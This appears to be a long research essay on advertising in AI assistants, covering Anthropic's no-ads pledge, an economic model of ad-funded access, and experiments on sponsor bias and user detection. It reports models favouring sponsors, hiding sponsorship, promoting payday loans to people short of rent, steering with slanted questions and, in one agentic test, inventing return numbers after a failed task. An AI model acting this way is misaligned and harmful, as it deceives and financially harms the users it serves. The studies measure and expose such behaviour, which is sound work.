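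Anthropic's legal form only loosely supports its refusal of advertising. It is a public benefit corporation, which means its directors must weigh shareholders' interests, a stated public purpose, and the interests of people the company affects. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, "for the long-term benefit of humanity". A director could cite that purpose to oppose ads, or to support ads that pay for wider access.

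Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, can generally elect a majority of the board. The seven founders will together hold 50.1 per cent of the vote on most other matters, which should protect the pledge from outside shareholders who want advertising revenue, but not from the founders themselves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust.

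Anthropic could make a firmer commitment by giving someone else the power to enforce it. It could write the three promises into its contracts with subscribers, with a long notice period and refunds if it withdrew them. It could also extend the promises to commissions and let an outside auditor check its income from sellers. A ban on ads is easier to audit than a separation rule, since an auditor can look for the payments without working out whether they changed an answer.

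### Who pays for free access

The main objection to Anthropic's refusal of ads is that advertising pays for people who cannot or will not pay. OpenAI presented its ads from the start as a way to expand access. Anthropic answers that it is investing in smaller models to keep its free version good, and may offer cheaper subscriptions and regional prices. It has also supplied AI tools and training to educators in more than 60 countries and gives nonprofits a discount. These measures help, but they depend on paying customers to cover the cost, and Anthropic has not said how much free use it can support.

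Ji, Xu and Feng (2026), in *Monetizing Intelligence*, published an economic model of this choice in October. They assume a single company with no competitors. It offers several plans and chooses the quality of the answers (q), the amount of advertising from 0 to 1 (a) and the price for each. Quality can mean a better model or simply more messages. Users differ in how much they value quality (v), which is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the company cannot see any one user's value. A user's benefit from a plan is:

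benefit = v × q × (1 − d × a) − price

Here d is the share of quality lost at full advertising, either because sponsors worsen the advice or because wary users share less information. Better answers cost the company more to produce, but they also make the ads beside them more valuable. This added value is m, the extra advertising revenue from each unit of quality at full advertising.

If the company sells only subscriptions, it serves only the upper half of users. Someone with a v of 0.4 would get some value from a basic plan, but offering that plan would tempt other subscribers to switch down, and the company would have to cut its other prices to keep them. Ads can make this user worth serving. For users in the lower half, the company chooses this quality, or zero if the result is negative:

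q = (2v − 1) × (1 − d × a) + m × a

In one of the paper's examples, d is 0.6 and m is 0.2. With full advertising, the user with a v of 0.4 gets a quality of −0.2 × 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.12. If a regulator caps advertising at half the maximum, quality would be −0.2 × 0.7 + 0.1 = −0.04, so the company supplies nothing. The cap reduces the annoyance but also cuts the revenue that made this user worth serving.

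The formulas divide users in that example into four groups:

| Users, from least to most interested in quality | Plan when ads are allowed | Compared with subscriptions only |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest 25% | Ads, with no useful service | No change |
| Next 42% | Full advertising | Better off |
| Next 18% | Some advertising | Worse off |
| Top 15% | No ads | Worse off |

The top group ends up worse off even though its service is unchanged. The middle plans have become worse, so top subscribers are less tempted to switch down and the company can charge them more. The user who values quality most pays about 5 per cent more.

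In this example, users as a group are about 17 per cent worse off than with subscriptions alone, even though more of them have a useful service. The company's profit rises by more than users lose. A slightly tighter cap would make users as a group even worse off, because it would take the service away from those with the lowest v who now have it. A complete ban would make users as a group better off, but the quarter of users with a v between 0.25 and 0.5 would lose their service.

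A moderate cap benefits users most in another example, where full advertising reduces quality by 90 per cent. Users' total benefit is 0.049 with advertising capped at 78 per cent of the maximum, compared with 0.042 under a ban and 0.032 with no limit. Ji and colleagues chose these numbers as an illustration and did not estimate them from data on ChatGPT or any other product, so a regulator cannot use the model to decide where to set a cap.

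The model also fits Claude imperfectly. In the model, a company that cannot sell ads offers nothing to the lower half of users, whereas Anthropic offers a free version, perhaps because some free users later subscribe. Competition matters too, since a ChatGPT subscriber who faces a higher price can move to Claude. Still, a ban can leave some people without a service they value, as argued in the reply about free access. How much advertising harms the people who keep the service depends heavily on d, which an effective separation rule could reduce without cutting the number of ads.

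## Tests of whether models favour a sponsor

OpenAI's promise about ChatGPT and Anthropic's about Claude do not stop a travel company that builds on their models from asking for sponsored recommendations, so whether users see them depends largely on how the models respond. Researchers test this by writing system prompts that favour a sponsor. The results show what models do when given such prompts, but they are not evidence that any company uses them.

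### The flight-booking test

In the test by Wu and colleagues, a customer asks a booking site's assistant for a flight from New York to Mumbai. The model can recommend either of two flights with similar schedules, one costing $500 to $699 and the other, on an airline that sponsors the site, costing $1,200 to $1,500. One version of the system prompt includes an instruction to "prioritize displaying flights from" three sponsoring airlines, and another includes a statement that company guidelines recommend favouring them. The researchers drew the sponsors at random for each trial, so any general tendency to recommend a particular airline should average out. They ran 100 trials for each combination of model, type of customer and whether the model reasoned before answering.

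Of the 23 models, 18 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time, including Grok 4.1 Fast (83 per cent) and Qwen 3 Next (70 per cent). The rate was 50 per cent for GPT-5.1, 37 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro and 28 per cent for Claude 4.5 Opus. Claude's figure averages results with and without reasoning. Claude never recommended the sponsored flight with reasoning on, which implies a rate of about 56 per cent with reasoning off. Across all the models, though, reasoning raised the rate for richer customers by 17.5 percentage points. The rate for poorer customers fell by 9 points, which could be due to chance.

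The experiment had no run without the sponsor instruction, so these rates do not exactly measure commercial bias as defined earlier. The rate without the instruction is probably low, because a neutral adviser has little reason to recommend a similar flight at twice the price. If it were 5 per cent, GPT-5.1's commercial bias would be 45 percentage points. The exact wording of the instruction seems to matter little, as the three versions produced no statistically significant difference.

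The models recommended the expensive sponsored flight to 64.1 per cent of richer customers and 48.6 per cent of poorer ones. The gap was 62 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1, 57 for Gemini 3 Pro (65 per cent of richer customers and 8 per cent of poorer ones) and 2 for Claude 4.5 Opus.

Some of the gap may reflect the customers' reasons for travelling rather than their wealth, however. The prompt gave the richer customers jobs such as neurosurgeon or lawyer and had them flying to Mumbai for a concert, a retreat or a holiday. The poorer customers worked in warehouses or fast food, for example, and most had a family, housing or work emergency.

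### What the customer is told

In a second experiment, the customer had already chosen the cheaper flight and asked to book it. Wu and colleagues measured how often the model mentioned the sponsored flight anyway and how it described that flight, using GPT-4o to classify the replies. The figures below are averages across the conditions in the results tables. The last two columns count only replies that mentioned the sponsored flight.

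| Model | Mentioned the sponsored flight | Described it more favourably | Did not disclose the sponsorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100% | 96% | 37% |
| GPT-5.1 | 88% | 36% | 89% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80% | 19% | 70% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 74% | 2% | 98% |
| Qwen 3 Next | 71% | 64% | 69% |

Because the sponsors were chosen at random, an even-handed model should describe the sponsored flight more favourably at most half the time, and less often once it takes price into account. Grok 4.1 Fast and Qwen 3 Next described it more favourably much more than half the time. The researchers found no false statements about fares, times or stops, and most of the newer models nearly always gave the sponsored flight's price.

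The models did much worse on disclosure, on average leaving out the sponsorship in 65 per cent of the replies that mentioned the flight. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never talked up the flight, but it also almost never said that the airline was a sponsor. About 73 per cent of its replies mentioned a sponsored flight without disclosing the sponsorship, compared with 37 per cent for Grok. The system prompt didn't ask for disclosure, so an operator could probably improve these figures by asking for it, or could have its software add a sponsorship label.

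A third experiment tested whether models would recommend sponsored services that the customer did not need or that could do harm. In one part, a student asked for help with a maths problem, and the system prompt named study services as sponsors. Every model tried to solve the problem, but Grok 4.1 Fast also recommended a sponsor in 47 per cent of replies, Gemini 3 Pro in 39 per cent, Claude 4.5 Opus in 25 per cent and GPT-5.1 in none.

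In the other part, the sponsors were payday lenders, which make small, short-term loans at very high cost. The customer might be a few hundred dollars short on rent, or unable to afford insulin for a younger brother. Claude 4.5 Opus suggested the lenders in at most 1 per cent of replies. The other nine models in this part did so in at least 60 per cent, and GPT-5 Mini and Qwen 3 Next reached 100 per cent with little or no reasoning.

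This result is harder to excuse as obedience than the flight result, because the system prompt asked the models to promote the lenders only when they judged it "necessary for the user's benefit". A model could have fully followed that instruction without ever mentioning the lenders.

### Repeating the test

Maier and colleagues repeated the experiments in May 2026 on GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They worked from the published description, and their first version contained three faults that produced plausible but badly wrong numbers.

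One fault was in the judge, the separate model that reads each reply and records which flight it recommends. The team had capped the judge's output at 64 tokens, and a judge that reasons first used them all before giving a verdict. The software recorded every such case as unclear, so the measured sponsored rate was 4.7 per cent, although the original results suggested about 65. Another fault was that several models returned their answers in a data field that the software did not read, so it stored blanks. Finally, the judge was given the models' reasoning as well as their replies. It counted the word "sponsoring" in the reasoning as disclosure to the customer, which cut the measured rate of concealment to 3 per cent, compared with a comparable original figure of about 96.

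All three faults made the models look less biased than they were. A company testing its own assistant could make the same mistakes in good faith and report almost no bias.

The main result held after the faults were fixed. The ten open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9 per cent of the time on average, ranging from 17 per cent for Phi-4-mini to 81 per cent for Qwen3.5-9B. The two OpenAI models averaged 53 per cent. All ten open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight more often to richer customers, though, as before, richer and poorer customers also had different reasons for travelling.

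The rates depend heavily on the judge. Maier and colleagues had three judges assess the same 1,000 replies, and the sponsored rate came out at 47, 65 and 71 per cent. The concealment rate varied even more, from 5 per cent with one judge to 33 and 34 per cent with the other two. Claude's 98 per cent in the earlier experiment came from a single judge, GPT-4o, so it is less certain than its small margin of error suggests.

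The payday loan result was as bad as before. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o promoted the loans in all 200 trials, and the open-weight models did so in 958 of 1,000. The team counted promotions with a keyword search, which would also count a reply warning against payday loans. It found no such errors in the 30 replies it read and estimated the error rate at below 2 per cent, but with a sample that small the rate could be as high as about 10 per cent. Even at that rate, the models would have promoted the loans in the large majority of trials.

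### The customer's savings and the company's commission

Wu and colleagues also gave the models the customer's wealth and the site's commission, which was 1, 10 or 20 per cent of the sponsored fare. They then used a logistic regression to estimate how much each affected the recommendation. The regression works in log-odds, the natural logarithm of P ÷ (1 − P), where P is the probability that the model recommends the sponsored flight. In simplified form:

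log-odds = base − β × (extra fare ÷ customer's wealth) + γ × (commission rate × sponsored fare)

The base is the model's general tendency to recommend the sponsored flight. A higher β means the model responds more to the cost to the customer, and a higher γ means it responds more to the company's commission. The researchers measured cost and commission in standard deviations so that β and γ would be comparable.

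If a sponsored flight costs $1,300 and an alternative costs $600, the extra $700 is 14 per cent of the wealth of a customer with $5,000, but only 1.4 per cent for one with $50,000. The site earns $130 on the sponsored flight at a 10 per cent commission and $260 at 20 per cent.

For Qwen-3 235B with reasoning, the base probability is 67 per cent (log-odds of 0.71), the weight on the customer's burden (β) is 0.80 and the weight on the commission (γ) is 0.23. If the burden rises by one standard deviation, the log-odds fall to 0.71 − 0.80 = −0.09, a probability of 48 per cent. If the commission rises by one standard deviation instead (about $100 on this ticket, if the three rates are equally common), the log-odds rise to 0.94 and the probability to 72 per cent. If both rise, the probability is 53 per cent. The model gives more weight to the customer's money than to the company's, but its base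 probability is so high that it still recommends the expensive flight about half the time when the burden rises by one standard deviation.

Most of the models were more sensitive to the customer's burden than to the commission. The estimates are rough, and for some models they mean very little. For example, Grok-3 without reasoning has a γ of 229, evidently because it chose the sponsored flight so consistently that there was almost no variation to explain.

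Maier and colleagues ran a similar test on GPT-3.5 Turbo, with 100 trials for each combination. The table shows how often the model recommended the sponsored flight.

| Commission | Customer has $500 | $5,000 | $50,000 | $200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 71% | 78% | 93% |
| 10% | 10% | 70% | 84% | 88% |
| 20% | 10% | 71% | 82% | 90% |

Raising the commission from 1 to 20 per cent never changed the rate by more than 5 points. The customer's wealth changed it by about 80 points, but most of that change came between $500 and $5,000, where the customer becomes able to afford the sponsored fare. The model seems to respond to the request to favour a sponsor, but hardly at all to how much the sponsor pays. A large commission would still matter in practice because it gives the operator a stronger reason to write the request.

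Maier and colleagues present their base figure for this model, 0.81, as a close match for the original 0.86, but the two are in different units. Their figure is in log-odds, equivalent to a probability of 69 per cent, while the original is already a probability. The overall pattern matches the original much better than this figure does.

### Asking for a comparison table

Maier and colleagues also tested what customers could do themselves by adding one of four short requests to the customer's message. The most effective request asked the model to list every flight in a neutral comparison table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one.

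| Request added to the customer's message | Ten open-weight models | GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard instructions to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest acceptable flight | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| Make a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable flight | 1.0% | 0.0% |

The title *Just Ask for a Table* overstates the table's effect. In the open-weight models, asking for the cheapest acceptable flight accounted for nearly all of the fall in the rate, and adding the table lowered it only from 2.4 to 1.0 per cent. The experiment did not test a table without the instruction to choose by price.

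Instructions in the system prompt were less reliable. When the researchers told GPT-4o to act only in the customer's interest, its rate fell from 45 to 26 per cent. In the original study, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90 per cent of the time even with a similar instruction. An operator that wants neutral advice would do better to remove the request to favour sponsors than to add an instruction to put customers first.

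The comparison table works for flights because the harm appears as a higher price and the better choice is already on the list. It would not help if a paid ranking had removed the cheaper flight before the model saw it. It is also a poor fit for customers who care about legroom or a short layover, which are harder to rank than fares, and people have to know to ask for it.

Payday loans lack the features that make the table useful. A table of two payday lenders would identify the cheaper one, but the customer may be better off with neither. The better option could be to ask the landlord for more time, which a table of products and prices would leave out. Maier and colleagues point out that people who need rent money within days are also in a poor position to shop around. The team tested the request only on flights.

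The researchers conclude that safety training is the only control left on the promotion of harmful products. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never promoted payday lenders, even when the system prompt named them as sponsors, which shows that a model can decline to do so. But a simpler control is for the operator to refuse payday lenders as sponsors.

### Whom the agent works for

A system prompt could also tell an agent whose interests it serves without asking it to favour anyone. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) cites an experiment by Wadi and Ma, *Whom Do AI Agents Work For?* (2026), that varied the party for whom a shopping agent acts. According to the experiment paper's subtitle, role assignment "induces sponsorship bias". If that holds widely, an inspector who checks a system prompt only for requests to favour a sponsor could miss the cause of biased recommendations.

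In *Loyalty Capture*, So and Imas (2026) measured a similar effect inside a fictional company. They asked eight models how much of a spending plan to cut, and showed them that the chief executive would receive a $250,000 bonus if operating income reached $9.8 million. They used two sentences in the system prompt to tell the model whether it reported to the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor. They asked for objective advice in every version.

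Models that reported to the chief executive recommended cutting 8.1 percentage points more of the budget when the company was about to miss its target than when it was on course to meet it. For models that reported to the auditor, the difference was 4.3 points. The 3.8-point gap between the two is modest and falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. A follow-up gave stronger evidence, with a difference of 12.2 points when the bonus belonged to the model's boss and 4.2 points when it belonged to another executive.

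A model that reports to a travel site might similarly favour options that earn the site a commission, but this experiment did not test advice to consumers. Three of the eight models showed no significant effect, and most of those tested were older or smaller models such as Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

In an experiment described by Columbia Business School, AI shopping agents were less likely to choose a product when it was labelled "Sponsored" and more likely when it was labelled "Overall Pick". The models in the flight test therefore probably favoured sponsors because the operator asked them to, and not simply because they saw that an airline was a sponsor.

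### Newer models

Most of the models in the flight tests now have newer successors. OpenAI has followed GPT-5.1 with GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic has followed Claude 4.5 Opus with Claude Opus 5, and Google has followed Gemini 3 Pro with Gemini 3.1 Pro. DeepSeek and Qwen also have newer versions. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o were already old when the reproduction used them. The flight results may not apply to any of these successors, and the newer tests measure different things.

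*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on everyday tasks in simulated versions of services such as Gmail and Amazon. Each task put the model under one of six kinds of pressure, including pressure to favour a sponsor, and a judge checked whether the model misled the user about what it had done. Claude Opus 5 misled the user in none of the 472 runs the judge could classify, and GPT-6 Astra in 7 of 405. The rate was 15 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 25 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

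These figures combine all six pressures, and for most models the largest number of misleading reports came from orders that appeared to carry authority. They also measure honesty about the task, not favouritism, so an agent that chose a sponsor's product and said so would pass. In one case, GLM 5.3 FlashX rejected a sponsor's instruction during an Amazon return, then invented return numbers for a return that had failed.

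Li tested favouritism more directly, using GPT-6 Sol. The model asked a simulated shopper one question, then used the answer to choose between two products in a separate call that did not reveal the sponsor. The test was properly paired because it included runs with no commercial instruction, in which the model chose the sponsored product 40 per cent of the time. When the prompt said that the platform would benefit from one product but asked the model to remain helpful, none of the 40 choices changed.

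Explicitly instructing the model to ask a slanted question raised the figure to 70 per cent. For example, one pair of headphones might have better sound, which the shopper values most, while the sponsor's pair is more comfortable and both have the same battery life. The model asks whether comfort or battery life matters more, the shopper truthfully answers comfort, and the second call picks the sponsor's pair. Across the 40 cases, the slanted question left the shopper worse off in 12 and better off in none.

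The result for the mild instruction is encouraging, but it doesn't overturn the flight results. Li's prompt mentioned a benefit to the platform, whereas the flight prompts asked the model to favour sponsors. Li's prompt also went only to the call that wrote the question, not the one that chose the product. The 40 cases were variations on one simple template, so the test could easily have missed an effect of a few percentage points.

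The slanted question would be hard to detect from the recommendation alone. A judge rated all 20 recommendations it checked as consistent with the shopper's answers, including five that were clearly worse for the shopper. But in all 20 cases, it also flagged that the question had left out an important difference between the products.

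## Tests of whether people notice a sponsored recommendation

A biased recommendation does little harm if the user recognises and ignores it. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested whether users do so, using real models and a realistic online bookshop.

### Choosing an e-book

The researchers recruited 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books for two experiments, one in January 2026 and one in February. They preregistered both, recording their predictions and planned analysis in advance. Each participant chose one book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495 popular titles with an average price of $7.40. The software randomly marked a fifth of the books on display as sponsored, so people who paid no attention to the promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20 per cent of the time.

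One group used an ordinary search page with two sponsored books at the top of every ten. The other four groups talked to an assistant that ran on one of five models, which came from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.5), Google (Gemini 3 Pro), OpenAI (GPT-5.2), DeepSeek (v3.2) and Qwen (Qwen3 235b). For each request the assistant found five books, one of them sponsored, and displayed them in a row. The four chat groups differed as follows:

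- **Chat placement:** the sponsored book came first, and every book kept its catalogue description.
- **Persuasion:** the model wrote the descriptions, with instructions to push the sponsored book hard and never mention the sponsorship.
- **Persuasion with a label:** the model pushed just as hard, but a warning told participants that the chatbot would promote some books, and those books carried a "Sponsored" label.
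- **Concealed persuasion:** the model had instructions to push the sponsored book without raising suspicion, for example by keeping all the descriptions to a similar length.

Afterwards the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books it favoured.

| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Reported any bias | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% |
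| Chat placement | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| Persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% |
| Persuasion with a label | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% |
| Concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% |

Detection accuracy is the share of the books a participant named that were sponsored. Participants who reported no bias scored zero. In the persuasion group, 22.3 per cent of participants reported bias, and 80.1 per cent of the books they named were sponsored, so the group's detection accuracy was 17.9 per cent (0.223 × 0.801). Accuracy was low mainly because most participants reported no bias.

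About one person in nine reported bias even in the two placement groups, but their guesses about which books it favoured were not much better than chance. Some people will probably say yes to such a question whatever they have seen, so the 14.6 per cent who reported concealed persuasion are weak evidence that people noticed it.

### Position and persuasion

Putting the sponsored book first had little effect. People in the chat placement group chose it 6.8 percentage points more often than chance would predict, and the 4.4-point difference between chat and search could be due to chance. Persuasive text raised the rate to 41 points above chance. Because the software picked the sponsored books at random, that figure is close to the commercial bias defined earlier, but it measures what people chose rather than what the assistant recommended. The researchers found no significant differences between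 the five models.

A rule that governed only the order of products would therefore have left most of the effect in place. Keeping the sponsor's instruction out of the system prompt would have removed the effect. But participants in the chat groups could always see the other four books, so the experiment did not test what happens when a sponsor pays to keep a cheaper product off the list.

Salvi and colleagues also found that, in the persuasion group, the models' descriptions of sponsored books were on average 67 words longer than those of other books and nearly always contained superlatives or emotional language. The models played down the alternatives by adding caveats or describing them perfunctorily. These two tactics predicted a sponsored choice better than any form of praise did, but the researchers did not assign them at random, so the study cannot show that they caused the choices.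 If the tactics did cause them, labeling the sponsored book would still leave the lukewarm descriptions of the other four looking like honest advice.

The system prompts were stronger than those in the flight-booking tests. For the two unlabelled persuasion groups, they also included a statement that participants had consented to being deceived, which may have made the model more likely to comply. An operator could not truthfully write that about its customers. But the prompt for the labelled group did not include this statement, and more than half of that group still chose a sponsored book.

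### What the label changed

The rate was 5.7 points lower with the warning and label than without them, but the difference was not statistically significant. Adjusted for the number of comparisons, the 95 per cent interval runs from a fall of 15.2 points to a rise of 3.8. The warning and label may have made no difference, or they may have removed more than a third of the 41-point effect. The comparison is also weaker because the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two groups. The unlabelled group took part in January and the labelled group in February.

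Participants received an explicit warning before they started and saw labels much like those on search advertisements throughout, yet 60 per cent reported no bias. Some may have noticed the labels but thought that open promotion did not count as "bias", the word used in the question. The researchers suspect that people noticed the labels but did not take them into account when judging the chatbot's arguments. The models occasionally made this harder by presenting sponsorship as a sign of quality.

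### Whether people stood by their choice

Participants could keep their book or swap it for $1. Between 30 and 39 per cent of each group kept it, and the differences between groups were not significant. People in the persuasion groups were about as confident as the others that the book suited them. The researchers conclude that the models had created real interest in the books, since people who had merely given in would presumably have taken the money.

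The researchers then told everyone about the sponsorship and offered the choice again. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three persuasion groups, 3 points in the chat placement group and 1 point in the search placement group. The 1-point drop could be due to chance. In the unlabelled persuasion group, 26 of the roughly 152 people who had kept their book now took the dollar, and about five in six still kept the book.

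This is fair evidence that the assistant did not leave people with books they disliked, but it is limited because around six in ten had preferred a dollar to the book from the start. The design also made regret unlikely, because all five books were the catalogue's closest matches to the request and the sponsored one, chosen at random, was on average as good as the others. The experiment measured how far an assistant can steer people, but it could not measure the harm when a sponsor's product is worse or costs $700 more.

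### Steering people to a worse product

Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, built the harm into the choice. Participants decided how much to invest in each period, then picked one of two virtual funds that tracked the same index. One fund had a lower fee on each purchase and the other a lower fee on the final value. For an investment of x in each period, the investor ends up with:

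final value = (x − purchase fee) × (1 − final fee) × growth

Suppose fund A charges $1 a purchase and 10 per cent at the end, while fund B charges $8 and 4 per cent. Before growth, someone who invests $100 a period keeps 99 × 0.90 = 89.10 of each purchase with A and 92 × 0.96 = 88.32 with B. Growth is the same for both funds, so A is better for this person however the market moves. At $200 a period, B is better. Advice is useful because few people would see this immediately.

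The researchers told a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini to promote one of the funds, chosen at random. Compared with no advice, the share of people who chose correctly was 23.6 percentage points higher when the chatbot promoted the better fund and 29.3 points lower when it promoted the worse one. Because persuasion helped people in the first case, a general ban on persuasive language would also remove some good advice.

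In another version, the chatbot came from the investor's bank, and the researchers disclosed that the bank had a financial interest in the decision. This did not significantly change the chatbot's influence. Human advisers working for a commission also steered people, but less effectively. When promoting the worse fund, the bank's chatbot reduced correct choices by 13.6 points more than the human advisers did.

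An assistant can also lead people to spend more without a sponsor. Zac and Gal gave 265 people €15 each to buy clothing on Amazon and let them keep the change. People who used ChatGPT or Gemini spent more than those who used ordinary search, and a version of ChatGPT told to steer them towards more expensive items raised spending by more than €1 on average. The products did not have better customer ratings, although ratings are only a rough guide to quality. Since the ordinary assistants also raised spending, comparing a sponsored assistant with a search engine could overstate the sponsor's effect.

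### Earlier tests with hidden ads

Two earlier experiments suggested that people find it hard to recognise advertising in an assistant's replies. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot that inferred each user's interests and personality from the conversation and worked a relevant product into its reply. They divided 179 people into six groups of about 30, three using GPT-4o and three using GPT-3.5. For each model, one group saw no ads, one saw unlabelled ads and one saw ads with a small "Sponsored" link at the bottom right of the reply. Participants wrote stories, meal plans and cover letters for about half an hour, without knowing that the study was about advertising.

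Between 67 and 88 per cent of people in the groups shown ads noticed products or brands, but fewer recognised them as advertising. Some mistook the advertisers' links for references, which made the replies look better sourced. About half of those shown the "Sponsored" link did not notice it, and only a few clicked it.

Participants who received unlabelled ads from GPT-4o rated its replies the most credible, helpful and relevant, higher than participants who used GPT-4o without ads did. Each group had only about 30 people, so the ranking could easily change in a larger study. Ratings were lower when the GPT-4o ads carried the link. Once participants learned about the advertising, many called it manipulative or intrusive. The high ratings for replies with unlabelled ads are a further reason to be cautious about OpenAI's reports that trust in ChatGPT has held up.

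Participants were more likely to ask the chatbot about ads than to click the link. About 18 asked, and others told it to leave the products out. One complained that the chatbot had denied being paid to advertise. A label in the corner is of limited use if the chatbot's answers contradict it, so a disclosure rule should cover answers to direct questions as well as the page design.

More people noticed the influence in *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024), where a GPT-4 shopping assistant steered participants towards one of two products in a hypothetical purchase. Sixty-one per cent noticed, perhaps because steering is easier to spot with only two products. About 36 per cent of participants would have chosen the other product if the assistant had steered the other way, and the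 effect was weaker but still significant among those who had noticed.

### Where people prefer to see an ad

Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMAdBench*, studied where people prefer an ad to appear when the answer stays the same. They took 258 conversations, each with a finished answer and a matching ad, and placed the ad before the answer, early in it, late in it or after it. Readers compared two positions at a time, with and without a "Sponsored" label, on six questions, including which version read more naturally and which they preferred overall. This produced 18,576 judgments.

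The researchers turned the comparisons into preference scores that add up to one, so a position people neither favoured nor disliked would score about 0.25.

| Position of the ad | Without a label | With a label |
|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| Early in the answer | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Late in the answer | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| After the answer | 0.28 | 0.36 |

Readers preferred an unlabelled ad late in the text, where it presumably read like part of the advice. They preferred a labelled ad at the end, where they also said they would be most likely to click. Advertisers therefore need not lose many clicks when a labelled ad goes below the answer, as it does in ChatGPT. However, the clicks were hypothetical, and the comparison drew attention to ads that a reader might otherwise have missed.

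Readers' preference for smoothly blended ads is a poor basis for a rule, because an operator that chose the format users liked best could end up with the one they were least likely to recognise as advertising. Replacing the readers with models would not help either. The eight models that Ai and colleagues tested as judges were inconsistent, and even the most consistent one changed about a quarter of its verdicts when the two versions swapped places.

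### Disclosures that had more effect

The disappointing results for labels do not show that disclosure always fails. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a government policy. They measured support for the policy on a 100-point scale before and after:

- With no disclosure, support rose by 12.6 points.
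- With a prominent label saying that the content was AI-generated, it rose by 13.1 points.
- With the same label and a card quoting the chatbot's instructions, it rose by 6.3 points.

People already knew what was on the plain label, since at least 98 per cent in every group realised they were talking to an AI. They learned from the card which position the chatbot would argue for, how it would persuade them, and that it was instructed to hide its aim. The card was far more specific than a warning that a chatbot will promote some books or that a bank has an interest, which may explain its larger effect. But opinions about policy may also be easier to protect than a choice between products, and nobody has yet tested the same card on shoppers.

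A travel site's version of the card might say that its assistant is instructed to recommend Airline S, which pays the site a commission, and not to mention it. Most operators would probably drop the instruction rather than display that sentence. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that their card also made people more critical of the campaign behind the chatbot and more willing to see it penalised. The method relies on operators reporting their instructions truthfully, so the researchers want these disclosures to be binding and open to audit.

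The timing of a warning may matter too. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues tested a browser tool that monitors a conversation and warns the user when it detects manipulation, including flattery and favouritism towards a brand. They divided 150 people into five groups. People without the tool followed 71.7 per cent of the manipulative recommendations. Immediate warnings reduced this to 53.7 per cent. A briefing beforehand had no significant effect, and requiring people to type a response to each warning brought no clear benefit.

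People in this experiment could also flag suspicious replies, but 80 per cent never did. Those who received the immediate warnings resisted more but flagged no more replies than the rest. In the GPT-4 shopping test, by contrast, many people noticed the steering and followed it anyway. A regulator that wants to know whether a disclosure protects people should measure what they choose, because asking whether they noticed can overstate or understate the protection.

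### Cases nobody has tested

None of these experiments tested ChatGPT's arrangement, which places a labelled ad below an answer that OpenAI promises will remain independent. In the e-book experiment, the label accompanied a strong sales pitch from the model. The nearest comparison is the chat placement group, where the descriptions were neutral and sponsorship had a small effect, but those books had no label. A direct test would give people the same neutral answer with a labelled ad, an unlabelled ad or no ad below it, and record what they bought. This would measure the ad's effect on people's choices, but a separate paired test would still be needed to establish that the answer was neutral.

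The experiments were also short. A typical participant took about 11 minutes to finish the e-book task, using an unfamiliar assistant. Someone who has used an assistant for a year might have learned to discount its sponsored suggestions, or might trust it so much that they no longer check them. With practice, people might also understand the labels better or start ignoring them.

The largest gap is in decisions that people cannot easily reverse. The fund experiment used virtual investments, and the other product tests involved books, clothing or hypothetical purchases. Researchers have shown that many models will promote a payday loan to someone who is short of rent, but they have not shown how often that person would take it. They could hardly let participants take out real loans, so the evidence would probably have to come from hypothetical choices or lenders' records.

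## Shopping partners, sponsored agents and advertising tools

A company can pay to reach an assistant's users without buying an ad beside an answer. It can pay the assistant's maker a commission on sales, sponsor an agent that represents the company, or pay the owner of an outside tool that the assistant uses. A promise about ads may not cover these payments.

### Buying through ChatGPT

In September 2025 OpenAI launched Instant Checkout, which put a "Buy" button beside some products ChatGPT suggested. Users could confirm the order, shipping and payment without leaving the chat, and the shop paid OpenAI a fee. Fortune's *OpenAI rolls out purchases direct from ChatGPT in a radical shift* (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying the results were "organic and unsponsored, ranked purely on relevance to the user". OpenAI also said the fee did not affect the results.

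A fee like this creates a conflict of interest even if every shop pays the same rate. At 2 per cent, for example, OpenAI would earn $3.00 on a $150 pair of hiking boots, $1.80 on a $90 pair, and nothing from a shop that had not joined. Ranking by expected revenue would favour expensive boots and participating shops.

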